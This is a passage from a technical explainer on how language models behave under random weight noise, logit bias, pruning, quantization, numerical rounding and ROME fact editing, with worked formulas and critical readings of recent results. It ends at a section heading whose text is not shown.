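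Watkins takes this as evidence that normalisation is not the main cause. It also weakens the idea that the answers map an ontology in the embedding space, since the same kind of answer appears when the model is given no point in that space to define. A simpler reading is that these are the definitions to which a model assigns the highest probability when it has no usable information about the word. GPT-3's definitions of glitch tokens support this reading. For example, it defined " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture".

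## Random noise added to all the weights

GPT-J could sometimes still define a word after Watkins added a random vector to the word's embedding that was longer than the embedding itself. Models similarly tolerate random noise added to all their weights, and larger models sometimes score higher with the noise than without it. Gan and Isola call the region around a trained model's weights a neural thicket because they think many of the slightly different models there are experts at particular tasks.

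### How many noisy copies match the original

Gan and Isola made noisy copies of Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, using a standard deviation (σ) of 0.001. Their tasks included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. They define solution density as the probability that noise improves the score by at least a margin m:

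δ(m) = P[ score(w + σ·ε) ≥ score(w) + m ]

Density rose with model size at every margin tested. With a margin of zero and 500 copies per model, it rose from 0% in the smallest model to 64% in the largest on GSM8K, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown.

The larger models tolerate the noise even though it moves their weights farther. The total length of the noise is about σ times the square root of the number of weights, which is 22 for half a billion weights and 179 for 32 billion.

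It is less clear that the noise makes large models better. With a margin of zero, a copy counts even if it only equals the original. Gan and Isola also generated the answers at temperature 1, so the model picked each token at random according to its probabilities, and even the unperturbed model's score would vary from run to run. If noise had no effect on ability, about half of the copies would still match or beat a typical score of the original, and 64% and 60% are not far above half. The change from almost none to more than half is much too large to be chance, but it mainly shows that the noise damages nearly every copy of a small model while leaving most copies of a large one unharmed.

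Their second measure, spectral discordance, describes how little the tasks agree about which copies are best. They rank all the copies on each of seven tasks, calculate the correlation between the rankings for every pair of tasks, and subtract the average from one:

D = 1 − (average correlation between two tasks)

D is 0 if the same copies do best on every task and 1 if the rankings on different tasks are unrelated. With seven tasks, D cannot exceed 7/6, or about 1.17. D rises with model size, and Gan and Isola conclude that the copies of larger models are specialists.

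Another explanation is possible. In a small model, some draws of noise probably do more damage than others, and a badly damaged copy does worse on everything, so the rankings agree across tasks. Noise does little damage to a large model, so more of the differences between copies come from luck in the test, which is unrelated from one task to another. D would then approach 1 even if no copy had a speciality. Ranking the copies separately on two halves of each task's questions would help distinguish the two explanations, because a real specialist should rank highly on both halves.

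To find what causes thickets, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves, using a mixture of lines, sine waves, square waves and other shapes. They then made 1,000 noisy copies of the network and gave each the beginning of a straight line. The copies continued it in many ways, and a few followed the line closely. In an untrained network, the same kind of noise hardly changed the output. A network trained only on lines was already so accurate that noise could not improve it. Variety in the training data therefore seems to matter in this small network, but Gan and Isola leave open whether it also explains the results in language models.

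### RandOpt

Gan and Isola use the noisy copies in a method called RandOpt, which adapts a model to a task without calculating any gradients. It has three steps:

1. Draw N random seeds and make a noisy copy of the model from each, with σ set to 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score every copy on 200 training questions and keep the K best.
3. Give each new question to all K copies and return the most common answer.

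N was usually 5,000 and K was usually 50. The copies don't depend on one another, so many computers can test them at the same time. A run with 2,000 copies of OLMo-3-7B took 3.2 minutes on 200 processors.

RandOpt raised the accuracy of the three-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model from 79.8% to 87.1% on GSM8K and from 10.0% to 58.4% on Countdown. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, reached 83.2% and 32.6% with the same amount of training computation, but it gave only one answer per question, while RandOpt took a vote among 50 copies of the model. Gan and Isola also combined voting with evolution strategies, which use random noise to update the weights over many rounds, and reached 87.9% and 61.9%. When they trained the original model on answers from the 50 copies, it gained most of the benefit without voting, scoring 84.3% on GSM8K.

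Some of the improvement comes from the format of the answers, because GSM8K's strict scoring rejects a correct number if it doesn't follow the required marker. In one run with the same Qwen model, RandOpt's final accuracy was 86.7%. Corrected formatting accounted for 19.0 percentage points of this and newly solved problems for 12.3, while 0.7% of the questions went from right to wrong. These figures imply the original model got only about 56% under strict scoring, compared with 79.8% in the main results, so the size of the gain depends heavily on how strictly answers are scored.

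Because of an error in the code, matrices of the same shape received the same noise, but this seems to have made little difference. In a smaller test on Countdown, independent noise gave 55.6% and the original code gave 54.0%.

### The best of many copies

Choosing the best copy makes noise look more helpful than it is. If 1,000 independent noisy copies were all only as good as the original, the best of them would still score about 11 points higher on 200 questions by luck alone.

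*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) found that the best noisy copy of OLMo-3-7B gained 11 points on the Countdown questions used to select it, but only 2.4 on new ones. On 200 new questions, a sample of the 50 selected copies averaged 69.7%, hardly better than the 69.4% average for random copies. The original model scored 67.7%.

Testing on new questions removes the bias from selection, but chance still affects the scores. Comparing the two models on the same questions reduces this effect. Suppose a copy and the original answer the same 200 questions and disagree about 20 of them. Only those 20 can affect the difference between the scores, so the standard deviation of that difference due to chance is about √20/200, or 2.2 percentage points. It would be 4.9 points if the two models had answered separate sets of 200 questions. Dufour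 and colleagues used paired comparisons like this for their main test.

### Noise without any change to the weights

Dufour and colleagues reproduced RandOpt's gains and then asked which parts of the method produce them. They describe RandOpt as one case of a more general procedure, perturb-select-vote. This procedure makes many variants of a model, by adding noise to the weights or in some other way, keeps those that do best on a small set of questions, and combines their answers by vote.

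On Countdown, adding noise to all the weights of OLMo-3-7B raised accuracy from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to any single layer produced a large part of this gain, and later layers were the most effective. Experiments within the first layer perturbed one matrix or set of scaling weights at a time. Perturbing the weights that write directly into the residual stream recovered the full gain, while perturbing the query and key matrices, which can only change how attention is distributed, recovered 85% to 89%.

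They then left every weight unchanged and perturbed only the logits. Each variant has its own list of random numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, and adds the same list to the logits at every step of every answer:

perturbed logits = logits + σ·ε

A variant with a positive number for some token therefore favours that token in every context. With σ = 2, a setting they used for OLMo-3-7B, the bias multiplies the probability of a token with ε = 1, relative to a token with ε = 0, by e² ≈ 7.4. This matters mostly when the top tokens have similar logits. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, the bias reverses their order 36% of the time, but if it is 8 higher, it does so only about 0.2% of the time.

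The most careful comparison uses Gan and Isola's own code and questions, with 5,000 variants of each kind and a vote among the best 50. For OLMo-3-7B, the accuracies were

| Task | Original | Noise on all weights | Bias on logits | Voting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
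| Olympiad problems | 27.0% | 38.0% | 39.9% | 38.2% |
| Programming | 62.8% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| Putting a story's sentences in order | 64.0% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.2% |
| Classifying chemical reactions | 28.6% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 36.3% |

Dufour and colleagues repeated this test on three smaller Qwen2.5 models. In 22 of the 28 combinations of model and task, they found no statistically clear difference between noise on the weights and noise on the logits. Of the other six, logit noise did better in the three with mathematical tasks and worse in the three with non-mathematical tasks.

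Such comparisons are fair only if both methods use the same number of variants. In another set of runs, which allowed longer answers, logit noise reached 81.3% on MATH-500 with 1,000 variants, while weight noise reached 74.7% with 1,000 and 80.7% with 5,000. The advantage of logit noise is 6.6 percentage points when both methods use 1,000 variants, but only 0.6 points when weight noise uses 5,000.

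The last column of the table shows results without any perturbation or selection. The unchanged model answers each question 50 times at a temperature of 0.7, and the most common answer is taken as final. Voting alone accounts for most of the gain on nearly every task. Gan and Isola had reported a much weaker result for it, 66.8% for this model on Countdown, compared with 92.0% here. Different sampling temperatures could explain part of the gap. The weakness of plain voting had been one reason to think that the noisy copies contributed something beyond voting.

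Selection matters more in weaker models, whose most common answer is often wrong. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model scored 12.5% unperturbed and 24.9% with voting alone, but 33.2% with selected weight noise and 40.4% with selected logit noise. Selection can help because each variant keeps the same perturbation for every question, so its score on the first 200 questions is evidence of how it will do on later ones. Ordinary sampling has no fixed variants to select from because it makes new random choices each time.

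But the gains from selection may have little to do with skill. In the chemistry task, a model has to assign each reaction to one of ten classes, and always naming the most common class gives an accuracy of 31.9%. With either kind of noise, all three Qwen models scored exactly 31.9%. For the 1.5-billion-weight model this was a rise from 6.3%, which would look like a large improvement to someone who didn't know how common that class was.

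### Why noise in the weights acts like noise in the logits

Dufour and colleagues explain the similarity with a first-order approximation, which treats the effect of a small change as proportional to its size. If J(x) is the matrix of sensitivities of the logits to every weight on text x, then

logits(w + σ·ε) ≈ logits(w) + σ·J(x)·ε

Under this approximation, noise anywhere in the network adds a random vector to the logits. The location of the noise affects only the size and pattern of that vector, which would explain why noise in a single matrix works almost as well as noise in all the weights.

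The approximation was tested against the real effect of 32 draws of noise on OLMo-3-7B, using fixed texts. At positions where the noise changed the model's most probable token, the approximation gave the same new token in 89.7% of cases at σ = 0.001, 75.9% at 0.002 and 47.2% at 0.004. RandOpt uses σ values up to 0.003, so the approximation misses a substantial part of the effect of RandOpt's strongest noise.

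Because the sensitivities J(x) depend on the text, the same weight noise can favour a token in one context and suppress it in another, which a fixed logit bias cannot do. Weight noise could in principle produce a better reasoner this way. If it often did, combining it with logit noise should help, because each would contribute something the other lacked. But in nine of twelve model-task pairs, the combination was no better than the stronger method alone.

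The selected copies are scattered around the original weights rather than clustered in one region. The best 50 perturbations of OLMo-3-7B were almost exactly at right angles to one another, as random vectors in so many dimensions are. Averaging the weights of selected copies gave 68.4% on Countdown, only slightly better than the original model's 66.6%.

Dufour and colleagues show that RandOpt's gains don't require useful structure near the trained weights, at least in language models with up to seven billion weights. They don't claim to have ruled out such structure, and they say larger models may behave differently. Gan and Isola measured density in models with up to 32 billion weights.

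### Do single copies keep their advantage?

Gröger and colleagues tested noisy copies individually, without combining their answers by vote. They made 300 copies of each of 18 models, kept each model's 20 highest-scoring copies on one set of examples, and tested those on another set. On GSM8K, at least one copy still beat the original for 12 of the 18 models, and the average share of copies that did so was 20%. The result is modest because a copy that the noise merely didn't harm can also beat the original by luck on the second set.

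Their test of nine other behaviours, such as answering in a given language or copying the input, is more informative. They propose that adding a constant vector to a model's activations is enough to bring out most abilities, and that noise works when it happens to shift the activations in roughly the same way. They therefore measured how much they could rescale or rotate a trained vector before it lost half its effect. If a behaviour tolerates larger changes, more vectors can produce it, so noise should be more likely to match one of them.

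The results fit this prediction. The search found no successful copies in the quarter of cases with the narrowest regions, but found some in 17% of cases in the widest quarter. For the three behaviours with the narrowest regions, it found none in any model. In the eight models where the search succeeded for at least one behaviour, the correlation between region width and the share of successful copies was 0.43.

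Width may not be the cause, because wider regions in the same study also went with behaviours that the trained push produced more reliably, with a correlation of 0.64. Some behaviours may be easy to bring out by any means, which would give them both wide regions and many successful copies. Still, no copies succeeded for three behaviours, which shows that experts are not equally common for everything a model can do.

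### Random directions and the worst direction

A model's loss is a function of all its weights, and researchers often picture this function as a landscape with the trained model at a low point. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B farther and farther in a random direction, and tested the models on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and the refusal of harmful requests. Each score stayed nearly constant up to some distance and then collapsed. Different random directions gave almost the same curve. Chen and colleagues call the flat region a basin and found that it is wider in larger models, which agrees with the rise in solution density. In a Qwen model with half a billion weights, the scores declined gradually.

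The flat bottom depends on how one measures performance. When Chen and colleagues used the probabilities the model assigned to answers, performance declined smoothly, with no flat part. Marking answers as right or wrong hides small changes in probability until a different token becomes the most likely. They argue that this only partly explains the flat bottom, because inside the basin a model often words its answer differently and still reaches the right result. This kind of variety also makes a vote useful.

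They then used gradients to find the direction that raised the loss most, and moved the weights in that direction by the same distance as the random noise had. In every model, even the smallest step they measured destroyed all the abilities they tested.

The difference comes from the number of dimensions. Noise with σ = 0.001 in a model with seven billion weights has a total length of about 84, but it is spread over seven billion perpendicular directions and moves the model by only about 0.001 along any one of them. A perturbation of the same length in a single direction moves the model 84,000 times as far along it. If the slope of the loss is close to zero, and λ₁ to λ_d are its curvatures along d perpendicular directions, then for small changes

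average increase in loss from noise ≈ (σ²/2) · (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)

increase from the worst change of the same length ≈ (σ²/2) · d · λ_max

The worst change to the weights does more damage than random noise of the same length, and the ratio is the largest curvature of the loss divided by the average curvature. If the largest curvature is a million times the average, the worst change does about a million times as much damage, as long as the quadratic approximation holds.

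The same reasoning explains how a model can keep working with noise in every weight but not without one critical weight. Suppose the critical weight is 0.8. Setting it to zero moves the model by only 0.8 in total, far less than the noise's 84, but it moves that weight 800 times as far as the noise typically does. The noise barely changes the weight, so the spike in the residual stream that depends on it also stays almost intact.

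Tolerance of random noise therefore guarantees very little about changes that someone has chosen, including those made by further training. Chen and colleagues prove a bound for this case. If S(w) is a model's score, between 0 and 1, averaged over noise of size σ, then

|S(w′) − S(w)| ≤ |w′ − w| / (√(2π)·σ)

Chen and colleagues describe the bound as loose. With σ = 0.003, a value they use for Qwen2.5-7B, it allows the score to fall from 1 to 0 once the weights have moved a total distance of 0.0075, but the model tolerates noise with a length of about 250.

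They also report that ordinary fine-tuning on data similar to the original training data does about as little damage as random noise of the same length. Fine-tuning on less similar data causes a sharper decline.

### Longer training and sensitivity to noise

A model can become more sensitive to noise in its weights even as it gets better at predicting text. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained small models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They then added the same amount of noise to each model, scaled for each matrix to the spread of its weights before training. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity.

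Early in training, the model improves faster than its sensitivity to noise grows, so its perplexity after noise is added still falls. Later, the growing sensitivity outweighs the improvement, and this perplexity begins to rise. The rise starts earlier when the noise is stronger.

Springer and colleagues prove that this happens in a much simpler network, which multiplies its input by two d × d matrices and has to learn a fixed linear rule. Such a network learns the components of the rule one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a component of strength s lowers the loss without noise by s². But the weights that represent it also amplify noise in the other matrix, which adds about 2dγ²s if the noise has standard deviation γ. The loss of the noisy network therefore changes by at least

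(2dγ² − s) · s

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a component of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, so it helps even with noise. Learning one of strength 0.3 raises the loss by 0.06. Late in training, only weak components remain to be learned, and learning each one makes the noisy network slightly worse.

The effect also appears in a model of more practical size, though with fine-tuning instead of random noise. After both were trained to follow instructions, a version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored 2% to 3% lower on several tests than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Springer and colleagues did not find this in OLMo-7B, which was also pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because it had seen only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B. The two versions of OLMo-1B also had different learning rates because they came from different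 points in one training run, a complication that the experiments on small models avoid.

Chen and colleagues seem to find the opposite, since the basin of a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights widened throughout training. But they stopped training at about 160 tokens per weight, eight times the amount usually considered efficient. Springer and colleagues' main experiments, on a model with 30 million weights, start at about that point and continue to more than 4,000 tokens per weight. A basin could widen at first and narrow later, but no one has tracked a single model through both stages with the same measure.

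The training method and learning rate also affect sensitivity. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares ordinary training with a method that looks for weights where the loss is low and stays low nearby. Noise did less damage to the models trained with this method, and the difference was greatest after the longest training. Higher peak learning rates and a shorter final decay of the learning rate also made models less sensitive. Chen and colleagues widened the basin of their GPT-2 model more directly, by adding fresh noise to the weights at each training step.

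All these experiments add noise and test the model immediately. If training continues instead, the effect of a much smaller change can grow. According to *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), two fine-tuning runs that differ by a slight perturbation can end in separate low-loss regions. Longer pretraining can make this more likely in language models, though it makes small image models more stable. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), researchers perturbed a partly trained model by only 0.00001 at a sensitive moment, then trained the original and perturbed versions for another 200 steps. Their losses remained close, but their most probable next tokens differed in 35.7% of cases.

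## What fails first when a model is pruned, rounded or damaged

An accuracy score counts a damaged model's mistakes but doesn't show what kind they are. Yang and colleagues compared a noisy model's mistakes with those of stroke patients who had aphasia, or loss of language. The model and the patients had to name the same 175 pictures.

The model, LLaVA 1.6, takes both images and text, and its language part has 13 billion weights in 40 layers. The researchers varied the strength of the multiplicative noise, the layer that received it and the share of that layer's units affected. They ran each combination with 50 seeds, for a total of about 37 million attempts. The 88 patients had taken the naming test over 1,007 sessions.

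In the table below, the rank correlation compares how often each picture led to a given kind of response in the patients and in the model. It is 1 if the pictures come in the same order for both and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Flatness measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the vocabulary when it gave that kind of response, with 1 being perfectly even.

| Response to a picture of a cat | Correlation | Flatness |
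|---|---|---|
| Correct ("cat") | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Semantic error, related in meaning ("dog") | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Mixed error, related in meaning and sound ("rat") | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Unrelated real word | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Formal error, related in sound only ("mat") | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| No response | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Invented word that sounds like "cat" | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Neologism, an invented word that doesn't | 0.08 | 0.83 |

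Yang and colleagues had predicted that formal errors and neologisms would not match. According to a long-standing theory of speech, people first select a word by its meaning and then assemble its sounds. A language model also selects among words, but it writes tokens and has no stage that assembles sounds, so errors from that stage should occur on different pictures. The researchers expected the first four kinds of response to match and left the prediction open for the remaining two.

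The six correlations are modest, each accounting for roughly 10% to 25% of the variation between pictures. The researchers did not correct for multiple tests, but all six p-values are below 0.0001, so correcting for eight tests would not change the result. The contrast with the two sound-based categories is less certain. The 95% interval for formal errors (−0.04 to 0.26) overlaps the one for semantic errors (0.17 to 0.46), and with noise in layer 19 alone, the correlation for formal errors reached 0.27. The comparison of error types also covers only one model. Four models with seven billion weights reached correlations of 0.21 to 0.27, but only for correct answers.

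The same pictures can be hard for both the patients and the model but lead to different errors. When failures to respond are excluded, the patients' most common error on a picture was never the model's most common one.

The mildest noise lowered the share of correct names by 5 to 10 percentage points. The strongest noise left 10% to 25% correct, and most other attempts ended in a neologism or no response. Both of those categories have flat distributions, so the damage seems to weaken the model's preference for any particular word before it destroys the output. Yang and colleagues also found that flatness and similar measures changed smoothly with the amount of noise, and they conclude that the model does not collapse suddenly. Curves averaged over seeds cannot rule that out, because 50 copies that each collapse suddenly at a different noise level would also have a smooth average.

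### Choosing an answer and writing one

Developers often prune models, removing weights, neurons or whole layers to make them smaller and faster. The measured effect of pruning depends strongly on the test. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed either 8 of the 32 attention blocks or 8 of the 32 feed-forward blocks from an instruction-following Mistral-7B.

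| Test | Intact | 8 attention blocks removed | 8 feed-forward blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, average of five tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| Generation, average of five tests | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |

A Qwen model of similar size still solved a simple addition problem in fluent English after four feed-forward blocks were removed. With eight removed, it began a sensible sentence and then kept repeating fragments like "your a year and your".

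He and colleagues followed the damage from the residual stream to the logits and then to the probabilities. Removing a single block hardly changed the direction of the first two vectors, except near the beginning and end of the network, but often changed the probabilities a great deal. They attribute this to the softmax function. For small changes, and at a temperature of 1, they derive

KL divergence ≈ ½ · Var(Δz)

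where Δz is the change in each logit and the variance gives each token a weight equal to its original probability. Suppose there are 100,000 logits with a typical size of 3, and one of them rises by 2. The direction of the whole vector turns by only about a tenth of a degree, but that token becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable relative to every other token.

This explains why similar logit vectors can give very different probabilities, but it can't fully explain the failures. Softmax never changes the ranking of the tokens, so a model that always writes its most probable token would write the same text without it. The direction of the logit vector depends mostly on thousands of tokens that the model would never choose, so it is a poor guide to whether the top choice has changed.

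The number of tokens the model has to choose probably matters more. A multiple-choice test needs only one, right after a prompt that is the same for both models. The answer letters were usually not among the most probable tokens, and their scores relative to one another changed less than those of the most probable tokens. In a written answer, each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so errors can build up, as they probably did in DeepSeek-R1. He and colleagues found that the outputs of the intact and pruned models were most alike at the first step and then quickly diverged. A model with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each token would complete a 200-token answer without one only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). With a 0.1% chance, it would succeed 82% of the time.

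A pruned model can still generate well if the neurons to remove are chosen carefully. In *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent chose which feed-forward neurons to remove from a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model that solves differential equations. Removing 12.5% to 15% of them lowered the model's score by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard method that removed the same share of neurons from every layer lowered the score by more than the permitted amount at every share tested. However, the score measures how closely the notation matches a reference answer, and the agent's largest removal did reduce the number of correct solutions.

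### Repetition and lost skills

Pruned models often get stuck repeating a phrase. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) pruned a Llama model by removing either parts within layers or whole layers, then fine-tuned it to recover some of the loss. They had it continue Wikipedia passages for 200 tokens. When the model always chose its most probable token, the share of texts that were mostly repetition rose from 26.6% to about 63% with either kind of pruning. With random sampling, the share rose from 5.9% to 12.4% after removing parts within layers and to 15.4% after removing whole layers.

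The intact model already looped in a quarter of its texts, so pruning makes an existing weakness worse. Lee and colleagues separate the risk of entering a loop from the risk of staying in it:

chance of a long loop ≤ R · ρ^ℓ

where R is the chance of entering a loop, ρ is the highest chance of staying in it for one more step, and ℓ is the number of steps that make the loop long enough to count. For a loop of 100 steps, ρ^ℓ is 37% if ρ is 0.99, but only 0.6% if ρ is 0.95. The model leaves a loop when it picks a token that breaks the pattern, so much depends on whether such tokens keep a reasonable probability. The researchers suggest that pruning removes some of these close alternatives.

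To test how much the start of a loop matters, researchers replaced two tokens at that point in the intact model's texts, choosing each replacement from the two most probable candidates, and let the model continue. Repetition fell from 26.6% to 10.8% when the model always wrote its most probable token, and from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling. The first result is better evidence, because the model would have written the same loop again without the replacements. With sampling, a second attempt would have avoided many of the loops anyway.

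Repetition does not by itself explain why pruned models stop solving problems. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from three models with seven or eight billion weights. In Qwen and Llama, removing certain layers sharply lowered mathematics and programming scores, though the text stayed largely free of repetition. In Mistral, removing layer 24 made the text much more repetitive without sharply lowering those scores, because the model gave a valid answer before it started rambling.

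Another arithmetic test used 200 prompts such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and scored only the first token of the answer. Removing a layer near the middle of Llama still caused a large drop in accuracy. An earlier mistake in the answer could not have caused this drop, so the missing layer must have contributed to the calculation itself. Removing layer 23 from Qwen led to many unmatched parentheses in its code. News summaries declined much less in quality in all three models.

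Some of these skills are hard to restore. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the models' layers and fine-tuned the pruned models on answers written by the intact models. Llama recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on generation. They then trained every remaining weight on GSM8K's training problems, which should be the easiest way to recover the skill GSM8K tests.

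| Model | Intact | After pruning | Best after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

After LLaMA-2-7B lost 1% of its weights, brief training on Chinese text restored most of its English. Removing entire layers seems to erase more of what the model had learned. The researchers do not rule out recovery from the loss of layers, since they trained with limited data and computing power.

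### Rounding as a perturbation of known size

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small number of allowed values. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.06 and 0.06. Four bits allow 16 values, so if they are evenly spaced, the step between them is 0.12/15 = 0.008. Rounding then moves a weight by at most half a step, or 0.004, and the typical error is 0.008/√12 ≈ 0.0023. With eight bits, the typical error is 0.00014.

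The four-bit error is therefore about as large as the Gaussian noise in RandOpt, where σ was between 0.001 and 0.003. If the group also contained one very large weight, such as 2, the step would grow to 0.14 and nearly all the other weights would round to the same value. Massive activations cause the same problem when developers round activations.

Rounding a model's weights affects its output much as random noise does, although rounding errors are not random. Felicio compared nine kinds of change, including several rounding and pruning methods, the removal of layers, and Gaussian noise. For a given model and text, all nine followed nearly the same curve relating KL divergence to how often the most probable token changed, with average deviations of at most 5.5%. The methods differed more on computer code, though total variation still predicted the token changes well.

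A simple model explains which decisions change. Let m be the gap between the scores of the two best options, and suppose that rounding adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ to it. The decision changes if the error is large enough to reverse the gap, which happens with probability

P(change) = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap is half of σ, the decision changes 31% of the time, but if it is three times σ, it changes only 0.1% of the time. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) applies this formula to reward models, which score other models' answers. In all 30 settings tested, it gave a safe upper estimate of the number of changes, but it did not for chat models that acted as judges.

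As in the tests by Dutta and colleagues, gains and losses in correct answers can nearly cancel. Rounding Qwen2.5-7B to four bits changed 6.37% of its judgements about which of two answers was better. It lost 94 correct judgements and gained 96, so its accuracy rose by only 0.07 percentage points. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models with equal accuracy can be right on different questions. If each is right on 60% of the questions, the share that both answer correctly can be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

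In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found the same pattern across 50 quantized models. On tests where the overall bias score did not change significantly, up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased. That figure comes from long conversations graded by another model, so some of the switches may be grading errors. On two multiple-choice tests, the figure was 13% to 14%. The original model's uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as its confident ones, as the formula would suggest. Four-bit rounding caused 4 to 6 times as many changes as eight-bit rounding, and larger models were not consistently more stable. Even when the overall score was stable, bias could increase by up to 18.6% for some groups and fall by up to 14.1% for others.

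The number of changed tokens does not determine how much harm they do. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B with two methods until each reached the same KL divergence on GSM8K, with nearly the same share of changed tokens. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points. Wanda, which also considers the size of the activations each weight multiplies, raised it by 4.8 points. But Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with many changed answers were clearly worse in multi-turn conversations, even when their accuracy on other tests had not dropped much.

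As rounding became coarser, from eight bits to three, the number of changed tokens grew steadily. This pattern ended at two bits, where 94% to 100% of the most probable tokens changed.

### Tiny rounding differences in long answers

Rounding also happens during calculation, even when the stored weights stay the same. Many models compute in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Suppose a program adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives a sum that rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the sum rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds back to 1.

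The order of such additions can depend on the type and number of processors and on how many prompts they handle at once. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models under 12 combinations of these settings, always using the most probable token rather than sampling at random. In one case, two runs produced the same text until "know" and "have" were almost equally likely to come next. One run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so each run added a different word and then continued from different text.

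When a seven-billion-weight reasoning model ran in BF16, a 16-bit format, more than 90% of its answers to 500 mathematics problems differed between settings, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit format. Accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. On a competition with 30 problems, the standard deviation was 9.15 points, or fewer than three problems, but answer length typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. For a model of the same size that writes much shorter answers, length varied by only 211 tokens.

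*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with another 16-bit format on the same hardware. TinyLlama, a model with about one billion weights, gave different answers in the two formats to 59 of 100 prompts. Where the answers first diverged, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, compared with 5.9 at matched points in answers that agreed. In 30 of the 59 cases, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16.

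To test whether these near-ties cause the divergence, the researchers recomputed the logits in 32-bit format only when the top two were less than 0.001 apart. This affected about 1% of the steps but raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of processor. The benefit disappeared when the processor handled eight or more prompts at once, because most of the error then came from earlier layers.

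Changing the format can change a model's text without changing the result. Only 26.2% of the programs that Qwen2.5-3B wrote were identical in the two formats, but 97.6% had the same outcome when run. In school mathematics, however, its final answer switched between right and wrong on 19% of the problems.

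## Edits to a single fact that break the whole model

Pruning and rounding change many weights at once, whatever those weights contribute. Model editing is meant to change one fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, and leave everything else as it was. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). A small number of single ROME edits ruined the whole model.

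### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME changes one matrix, the down-projection W of a feed-forward block in a middle layer. It treats W as a store of key-value pairs, where the key is the vector that enters W and the value is the vector that comes out. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) When a model processes the name "Space Needle", the block's intermediate activations at the last token of the name form a key k, and the value W·k adds information about the tower to the residual stream.

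Suppose an experimenter wants the model to answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle". The same name produces slightly different keys after different text, so ROME puts 50 short random texts in front of it and averages the results to get k. It then searches for a value v that would make the model answer "Paris" if the block produced v at that token. The search also penalises changes in what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower. Finally, ROME changes the weights:

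W′ = W + (v − W·k) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The difference v − W·k is the gap between the desired output, v, and the current output, W·k. C is a matrix that records how the intermediate numbers vary together, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. The denominator is a single number. The change is called "rank-one" because every row of it is a multiple of the same vector.

For any input x, the edited matrix gives

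W′·x = W·x + s(x) · (v − W·k), where s(x) = (kᵀC⁻¹x) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

If x is the key itself, s is 1 and the output is exactly v. For unrelated inputs, s should be close to 0. C⁻¹ helps because it gives little weight to directions in which keys vary a lot, so the update depends mostly on what is unusual about k. Suppose there are two intermediate numbers, C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and k is (1, 1). The denominator is then 0.01 + 1 = 1.01. The input (1, 0) has s = 0.01/1.01, so it receives about 1% of the change, compared with half if C were left out.

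### Single edits that destroy a model

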